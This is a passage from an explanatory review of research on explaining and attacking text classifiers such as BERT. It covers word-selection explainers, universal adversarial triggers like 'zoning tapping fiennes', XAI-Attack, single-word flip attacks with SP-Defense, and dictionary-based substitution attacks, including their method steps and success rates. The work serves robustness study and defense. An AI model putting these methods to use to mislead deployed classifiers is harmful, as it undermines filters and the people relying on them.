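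1. A separate language model turns each word of the text into a vector that reflects its context.
2. From each vector, the selector calculates a probability of keeping the word.
3. It draws a random selection according to these probabilities and replaces all other words with a neutral one such as "the".
4. The model under study classifies the result, and the selector learns to favor selections that lead to the correct label with few words.

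Li, Monroe and Jurafsky had used reinforcement learning to find necessary words, while Hwang and colleagues use it to find sufficient ones.

They tested the explanations on film reviews by giving the model only the selected words. Given 10% of the words, the model labeled 73.3% of reviews correctly with the selector's choice, 49.6% with LIME's and 47.4% with SHAP's. The best competing method, which needs the model's gradients, reached 58.9%. With the full text, the model reached 85.9%. At 5% of the words, the selector reached 56.7% and the gradient-based method 56.0%.

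The comparison favors the selector because it learned from the correct labels, which LIME and SHAP did not use. The selector could learn to recognize a positive review on its own and keep words such as "great", whether or not the model had relied on them in the full text. When the model mislabels a review, the selector's training also pushes it towards words that would correct the mistake, but a user would want to see the words that caused it. A comprehensiveness test would show whether the model needed the selected words.

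Training the selector takes many queries. Hwang and colleagues tried eight selections per review in each of 40 rounds, or 320 queries for every training review and 320,000 for a thousand reviews. LIME would use as many to explain 64 reviews at 5,000 queries each. But once trained, the selector explains a new text without querying the model.

A follow-up, *Explaining Black-Box Language Models* (Hwang, Lee and Lee, 2026), adds a graph of linguistic relations between words, so that the selector prefers words that belong together. For "not bad", such a graph could encourage the selector to keep both words. The researchers report that the method did better than other query-based methods and methods with access to gradients. Its accuracy was 82.9% on film reviews and 76.7% on a version of SST-2 that represents sentences as graphs.

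Coherent phrases are easier to read than scattered words, but a selector that favors them might miss an isolated word that decides the label, such as "Posting", the shortcut that Ribeiro and colleagues found in message headers.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe in words how particular input tokens influence an output (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*). They used existing explanation techniques to produce the target descriptions and needed only tens of thousands of examples. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was far more capable. This suggests that a model can use information about its own workings that other models lack. But the training also passes on any errors in the explanation techniques, so the descriptions, like other explanations,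 need to be checked by changing the tokens and seeing whether the output changes as described.

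## From 2024: words that mislead a model across many texts

A deletion score or a pivot set describes only one prediction, and a word like "great" may decide the label of one review but not the next. But some words push a model towards the same label in almost any text, as the names of groups do with some hate-speech filters. An attacker who knows these words can reuse them and needs few queries for each new text. Researchers showed in 2019 how strong this effect can be, and from 2024 they used explanation methods and large-scale tests to find such words systematically.

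### Triggers that work on almost any text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short sequences of words that cause a chosen prediction when someone adds them to any text. If $t$ is the trigger, $x$ a text and $\tilde{y}$ the label the attacker wants, the search solves

$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_x \big[ -\log p(\tilde{y} \mid t, x) \big]$$

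The search for a trigger starts with a sequence such as "the the the", uses gradients averaged over a batch of texts to estimate which replacement words would most mislead the model, swaps them in, and repeats. This requires access to the model's internals, but once a trigger has been found, anyone can use it without first querying the model.

The researchers excluded words that express sentiment, because adding "amazing" to a negative review would prove little. The search still found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a recurrent network's accuracy on positive film-review sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%. On negative sentences, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. A single word cut accuracy on positive sentences to 46%.

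The effect was stronger on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). When Wallace and colleagues put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.5% to 0.03%. The accuracy of a third model, which they had not used in the search, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%.

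They then counted how often each word occurs with each label in the training data. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with "contradiction". Words picked from these counts alone worked almost as well as the triggers from the search. Adding "tv" to entailment pairs lowered accuracy to 1.45%, and adding "naked" lowered it to 3.77%. An attacker with the SNLI training data could therefore find effective words without using any model.

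Word counts explained less in question answering. One trigger, placed before a passage, made a model answer "new york" to 47% of "where" questions. But triggers for other questions included words that never appear near the right answers in the training data. When the researchers built triggers from the words with the strongest associations, the best ones worked only slightly better than adding the false answer alone.

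Readers and simple filters can easily spot the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that look natural to people, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes an attempt to make such triggers for sentiment analysis.

### Two explanations for misleading words

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. Working mainly with images, they found "non-robust features", which predict the label well but mean nothing to people and stop being reliable when the input is changed slightly. A model trained only for accuracy tends to use these features because they improve its predictions.

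If the same is true of text, models trained separately on similar data should have similar weaknesses, so a text altered to fool one should often fool another. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats this as the main thing the theory explains. Misleading words should also be useful on ordinary texts, so a model that stops relying on them should lose some accuracy.

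Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the data instead. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels and $x_i$ standing for the presence of word $i$, this means

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Gardner and colleagues argue that understanding language is such a task. "Amazing" can appear in a negative review through negation or sarcasm, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. In real film reviews, though, the word occurs more often with praise. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to classify reviews benefits from this correlation, but they argue that using it shows nothing about understanding.

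They also explain why almost any dataset will contain such correlations. Suppose "amazing" is equally common with both labels, but whoever collects the texts rejects a negative one containing the word with probability $r$ and draws another. For every positive text with "amazing", only $1 - r$ negative ones remain, so the share of positive texts among those with the word is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

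With $r = 0.2$, the share is 55.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't bring it back to 50%. It only makes the imbalance easier to detect, as the test statistic shows:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share and $n$ the number of texts with the word. At 55.6%, $z$ is 1.1 for 100 texts and 5.6 for 2,500. A strict test that allows for SNLI's 28,000 different words requires a $z$ of about 5, so the same bias counts as an artifact only in a large dataset.

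If this explanation is right, we can find misleading words by counting, and changing the data should change which words mislead. Gardner and colleagues found far more artifacts in SNLI than earlier studies had, including ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". They then gave trained models single words as input, comparing the 50 words most associated with a label to the 50 least associated. For SNLI, the model's average confidence in the label differed by 8 to 15 percentage points between the two groups. For RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, it differed by only 2. They attribute this to the amount of data, but they also used a different model for each dataset. They add that a model may treat a word differently in a sentence.

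The two explanations are compatible, since a word that correlates with a label is a predictive feature that a small edit can add or remove. However, Ilyas and colleagues describe patterns that people can't make sense of, whereas anyone can see from a word count why "nobody" suggests contradiction.

### XAI-Attack: learning from the model's mistakes

Most attacks start with a text the model labels correctly. Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024), in *XAI-Attack*, start with texts it gets wrong, because a mistake may reveal a word that the model trusts too much. The method needs labeled texts that the model has not trained on, but it needs only labels from the model:

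1. It collects the texts that the model mislabels and explains each mistake with LIME or SHAP. The word that contributed most to the wrong label becomes a candidate.
2. It can filter out candidates that might change the true label.
3. It puts each remaining candidate at the front of texts that the model labels correctly and keeps the altered texts whose label flips.

One of the words it found for sentiment was "like". As a verb, "like" suggests approval, but in "a film like this" it only makes a comparison. If the model treats both uses as praise, adding "like" can make a negative review look positive.

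"Enjoy" is harder to judge. It occurs 512 times in positive training texts and 98 times in negative ones, such as "Hard to say who might enjoy this". Putting it before "not only unfunny, but downright repellent" changes the model's label to positive, though no reader would call the text positive. Putting it before "but it could have been worse" also changes the label to positive, but the new text may in fact be positive. Training a model to disregard "enjoy" could remove a useful clue.

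Bayer and colleagues therefore tested two filters. The first dropped a word if adding it changed the model's prediction for more than 30% of the texts in a class. For the second, they also explained the model's correct predictions and dropped any word that was the main reason for more than 1% of them in a class. Both filters can discard the words that affect the most texts.

#### Do people and other models agree?

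For each task, two people labeled 100 original texts and 100 texts altered using LIME with the second filter. Their accuracy across six test sets averaged 85% on the originals and 81% on the altered texts, while the attacked model, DistilBERT, was wrong on every altered text. The researchers call the two human results very similar, but the change varied by test set. Accuracy fell by about 12 points on film reviews, on pairs of possibly duplicate questions and on judging whether a sentence answers a question. It rose on two of the three entailment sets, probably by chance.

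The altered texts also fooled other models trained on the same data, as both explanations predict. On film reviews, a second DistilBERT labeled 19% of them correctly, BERT 34% and RoBERTa 62%. But on RTE, RoBERTa did worst of the three, with 43%. On question pairs it reached 77%, slightly above the human labelers.

#### Word counts and flips

For film reviews, Bayer and colleagues list six misleading words that they consider neutral. The table adds each word's $z$ value, calculated on the assumption that there are equal numbers of positive and negative training texts.

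| Word | Wrong label it causes | Negative training texts | Positive training texts | $z$ | Texts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strain | negative | 70 | 36 | 3.3 | 1,511 |
| slaps | negative | 52 | 23 | 3.3 | 849 |
| pedestrian | negative | 13 | 3 | 2.5 | 778 |
| earnest | positive | 42 | 96 | 4.6 | 397 |
| innocence | positive | 17 | 28 | 1.6 | 346 |
| provides | positive | 3 | 63 | 7.4 | 260 |

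All six words lean in the predicted direction, as Gardner and colleagues would expect. But the word with the strongest association, "provides", flipped the fewest texts, and it is the only one that would pass their strict test. Counting words in the training data therefore poorly predicts how much harm each can do. DistilBERT may also have learned some associations during its earlier training on other text. For example, "pedestrian" isn't really neutral, because critics use it to describe dull films.

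#### Training on the altered texts

Bayer and colleagues added the altered texts, with their original labels, to the training data and trained new models on it. They tested these models on Adversarial GLUE, a collection of texts that other attacks had altered and people had checked. The table shows accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | XAI-Attack, no filter | XAI-Attack, second filter | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
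| Film reviews | 32.4% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 44.6% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 58.0% | 80.3% | 64.2% | 54.3% |
| Duplicate questions | 55.1% | 78.2% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| Question and answer | 59.5% | 65.5% | 62.8% | 56.8% |

The largest gain was 23 percentage points, on duplicate questions, and came from the version without a filter. The human check covered filtered texts, so nobody tested how many of the texts behind this result had kept their true labels. The published accuracies for this task are all multiples of 1/78, which suggests that the test set had only 78 question pairs and that the gain would be 18 more correct answers. BAE, an attack that doesn't use LIME, raised accuracy by 19 points on the same task. On film reviews, the most accurate model came from a version of XAI-Attack that inserts the words at random positions. Its accuracy was only 50.7%, about what random guessing would achieve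 on two equally common labels.

SHAP was less useful than LIME here. Without a filter, models trained using SHAP did worse than ordinarily trained models on two of the six test sets. The researchers noticed that the words SHAP picked had little to do with the labels.

Training with XAI-Attack lowered accuracy on ordinary test sets by 0.1 to 1.8 points. This fits the prediction that misleading words are useful on ordinary data, and Bayer and colleagues make the same argument. In the film-review test set, for example, "strain" occurs in three negative texts and no positive ones, so a model gains no accuracy there by relying less on the word, although three texts can't account for much of the loss.

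The training can also create a new bias. If all 1,511 altered texts with "strain" were added to the training data as positive examples, the word would occur in 1,547 positive texts and 70 negative ones. A model could then learn to treat "strain" as a sign of praise. Gardner and colleagues showed, under strong assumptions, that edits remove a word's association with a label in biased data if they change the true label half the time. XAI-Attack is designed never to change the true label, and it keeps only the texts that fooled the model. Bayer and colleagues recommend reviewing the altered texts because these texts may introduce unwanted biases.

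### Measuring what one word can do

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports that many successful attacks change only one word. One-word changes accounted for 49% of TextFooler's successful attacks on film reviews and 66% of those by CLARE, which uses a language model to propose changes. The same words also kept reappearing. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology news.

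They therefore measured the harm each word can do. Let $D^+$ be the texts that the model $f$ labels correctly, and let $S(x, w)$ be all the versions of text $x$ in which $w$ replaces one word. The word's flip capability is

$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\big|\{x \in D^+ : f(x') \neq f(x) \text{ for some } x' \in S(x, w)\}\big|}{|D^+|}$$

If "Linux" can flip 49 of 100 news stories when placed somewhere in each, its $\kappa$ is 49%. The model's robustness $\rho$ is the share of all pairs of a text and a word in which the word can't flip the text, whatever its position. With $V$ as the model's vocabulary, it follows that

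$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

so $\rho$ is 1 minus the average flip capability. If a vocabulary had only three words, with capabilities of 50%, 10% and 0%, $\rho$ would be 80%.

A model that gives every text the same label has a $\rho$ of 100%, since nothing can flip the label. $\rho$ therefore makes sense only alongside accuracy.

#### Avoiding a million tests per text

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and film reviews in this study average 32 words. Testing every entry in every position would take about 960,000 queries for one review. Xu and colleagues ran this test once for each of two datasets, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor for news and 115 for film reviews.

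Their faster method first masks each position of a text in turn. For each masked version $x^{(k)}$, it calculates the gradient $g_k$ of the log-confidence in the correct label $y$ for the vector at position $k$. It then estimates the effect of putting $w$ there:

$$u_w^{(k)} = \log p\big(y \mid x^{(k)}\big) + g_k \cdot (e_w - e_{\text{mask}})$$

where $e_w$ and $e_{\text{mask}}$ are the vectors for the word and the mask. One gradient per position is enough to estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary. The method tests the most promising replacements on the model and stops after a set number of failures in a row, usually 512. In a second round, it tries words that have already flipped many other texts with the same label.

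The fast method counts only confirmed flips and may miss some, so it can underestimate $\kappa$ but never overestimate it. This makes its $\rho$ an upper bound. For BERT, it gave a $\rho$ of 91.5% on news and 86.4% on film reviews, while the full tests gave 90.9% and 83.8%. On film reviews, it needed 12,242 queries per text, about 1.3% of the number the full tests needed.

#### A few strong words and many weak ones

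In the full tests, the top 0.1% of words could flip the model's classification of about 39% of news stories and 49% of film reviews. The average capability is $1 - \rho$, which is 9% for news stories and 16% for film reviews, so the strongest words can flip three to four times as many texts as an average word.

Other words are harmful too. In the first dataset, 95% of all words can flip at least 6.5% of the texts, and in the second, at least 12.4%. This is likely because $\kappa$ also counts the effect of removing the word that $w$ replaces. If a short review calls a film "dull" and gives no other opinion, replacing "dull" with almost any word may flip the label, and the flip raises the $\kappa$ of each of those words. Much of an average word's $\kappa$ may therefore measure how fragile the texts are. To separate the effect of adding $w$ from that of removing the original word, researchers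 could compare $w$ with a mask in the same position.

The strongest words depend on the task. For news, seven of the top ten relate to technology, while for film reviews most are negative words such as "never". Xu and colleagues also removed the top ten words from training texts that contained them. This hardly affected accuracy on news, and on film reviews accuracy stayed above 70% for eight of the ten. So a word can mislead a model in many texts without being necessary in the texts where it naturally occurs, and deletion scores computed on those texts would often miss it.

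### SP-Attack and SP-Defense

SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest $\kappa$ and tries each one in every position of a text. It collects up to 50 versions that flip the label and returns the one that best combines natural wording with similarity to the original. The table compares it with two attacks that can change several words. The human results come from 100 texts per dataset on which all three attacks succeeded.

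| Attack on BERT | Success, news | People agreed with the original label | Success, film reviews | People agreed with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 80% | 72.4% | 69% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 82% | 90.0% | 83% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 87% | 93.5% | 93% |

If those 100 texts are typical, multiplying the two rates estimates how often each attack flips the model's label without changing the true one. For film reviews, the estimates are 50% for TextFooler, 75% for CLARE and 87% for SP-Attack. Choosing the best of up to 50 successful versions probably explains part of SP-Attack's lead.

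Once the strong words are known, attacking a film review takes 470 queries, compared with 1,460 for CLARE. Finding the words takes 12,242 queries per review, so searching 1,000 reviews would take about 12 million. An attacker would save that many queries only after attacking more than 12,000 texts. The search also needs gradients. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider with access to the model could calculate the list of strong words and leak it to others.

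SP-Defense trains the model mostly on texts with one changed word, keeping the original label. For half of each batch, it uses gradients to pick a harmful replacement. The other half mixes unaltered texts with texts where the replacement is either random or a word that occurs at least 2.7 times as often in another class. SP-Defense lowered SP-Attack's success rate by an average of 30.4 percentage points against BERT and 21.2 against DistilBERT over four datasets, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The journal version, *Single Word Change Is All You Need* (2025), reports the same averages. Success against BERT fell from 82.7% to 33.7% on news, but only from 82.1% to 68.8% on short film-review sentences, and success against DistilBERT on longer film reviews didn't fall at all.

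Some of the improvement is limited to texts the model has already seen. On film reviews, BERT's $\rho$ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% for training texts, but from 77.2% to 83.1% for new ones. An attacker needs only one word that flips a text, and even at 99.8%, an average of 40 of the 20,000 complete words that Xu and colleagues tested in this experiment could still flip each text.

SP-Defense doesn't check whether a replacement changes the true label. If training changes "a dull film" to "a delightful film" but keeps the label "negative", the model learns to ignore the word that should determine the label. Stable accuracy on ordinary texts suggests that this did little damage, but a proper test would use pairs of texts that differ by one word and have different true labels.

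### A dictionary of past substitutions

A strong word still has to fit into the text it is meant to mislead. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, therefore stored pairs of words instead, such as "brilliant" and its replacement "brainy". They chose 200 frequent words from IMDB reviews, attacked 100 reviews containing each word with a version of TextFooler, and recorded the replacements that contributed to a flip. Each pair then received the score

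$$\text{Score} = C + L + F - S$$

- $C$ is the fall in the model's confidence after the replacement.
- $L$ comes from an adapted version of LIME that fits a linear formula to texts with replaced words. It is positive if the new word pushes the label in the opposite direction from the old one.
- $F$ is the share of uses in which the replacement flipped the label.
- $S$ is a penalty for changing the meaning. (As printed, its formula has the wrong sign and would reward such changes.)

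The score also rises when a later attack with the same pair succeeds and falls when one fails. To attack a new review, the method looks up its words, applies the pairs with the highest scores until the label flips, and then undoes every change that wasn't needed. It keeps separate dictionaries for positive and negative reviews, because reversing a successful replacement rarely flips the label the other way.

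The attack flipped 98.51% of BERT's labels with an average of 29.11 queries. After the researchers had used 2,000 earlier attacks to adjust the scores, it flipped 99.70% with 27.49 queries. Explain2Attack, which learns important words from another dataset but doesn't rank the replacements, flipped 99.36% with 39.26 queries. The dictionary's main advantage is therefore that the attack needs about 12 fewer queries per text, though these averages exclude the queries used to build the dictionary.

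The figures are hard to compare with those from other studies. Just ranking the words of an average IMDB review takes 216 queries, but TextFooler needed only 107 in total here, compared with 1,134 in its original test. Enhos and colleagues may have attacked shorter excerpts or counted queries differently. They also trained BERT on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to fool.

A dictionary built from BERT also worked on other models, flipping 96.8% of a convolutional network's labels with 35 queries. This again fits the idea that models trained for the same task learn similar features. But when the researchers used BERT's dictionary to protect the convolutional network, by undoing suspicious replacements and taking a majority vote, accuracy on unaltered reviews was only 62%, compared with 90% using a dictionary built from that network itself. The models share enough weaknesses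 for an attack to succeed, since it needs only one replacement that works, but the defense depends on identifying the replacements that most affect the particular model.

### When the model is right to change its label

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would give. If it often fails to preserve these, many of its successes are texts on which the model gave a reasonable answer. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's success rate fell sharply once they enforced stricter limits. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports that most of the tested attacks produced unnatural language and didn't properly preserve the original label.

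In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge individual word replacements from four attacks on BERT. Combining the answers with a probabilistic analysis, they estimate that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. Adding similar texts to the training data and adding a further processing step reduced the attacks' success rate to below 5%. They conclude that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests.

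A change in meaning doesn't always change the correct label, however. Replacing a word in a football report with "Linux" changes the sentence's meaning, but the report is still about sport. The replacement breaks the rules of a synonym attack, but it is still good evidence that the model relies on the wrong words. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that only 16% to 23% of the words replaced in sentiment attacks appear in a dictionary of words that express sentiment. Many of the other replacements may distort the sentence without changing the correct label.

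Five English teachers read 100 sentences altered by the dictionary attack. On average, they gave 95.6 of them the original label, but they rated the similarity in meaning at only 3.6 out of 5 and called the wording "clunky" and "unnatural". Enhos and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted scores count every flip in the model's output, so some replacements that distort a sentence's meaning move up the list.

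In the SP-Attack study, people saw a label and said whether they agreed with it, which may encourage them to accept it. The 93% agreement on film reviews is therefore weaker evidence than if they had chosen the label themselves. Neither that study nor the one on the dictionary attack reports how often people agreed on the unaltered texts.

Wallace and colleagues did not have people check any of their triggers, and the objection applies to some triggers more than others. "Zoning tapping fiennes" expresses no opinion of a film, but "nobody" or "never" in front of a sentence could make a reader think the sentence is negated. "Championship" is harder to dismiss because it also reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to below 1%.

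The objection applies most to $\kappa$, because it counts label flips without checking meaning or grammar. If "never" replaces "always" in a review and the label changes, the new label may be correct. "Linux" is a better example of a real weakness, since one technical term rarely turns a report on sport or business into technology news.

XAI-Attack offers the cleanest evidence because it adds a word without changing the rest of the text, and people labeled both versions. They labeled 88% of the original film reviews correctly and 75% of the altered ones, so the added word probably changed or obscured the verdict in about one review in eight. DistilBERT mislabeled all the altered reviews, including the three quarters that people still labeled correctly.
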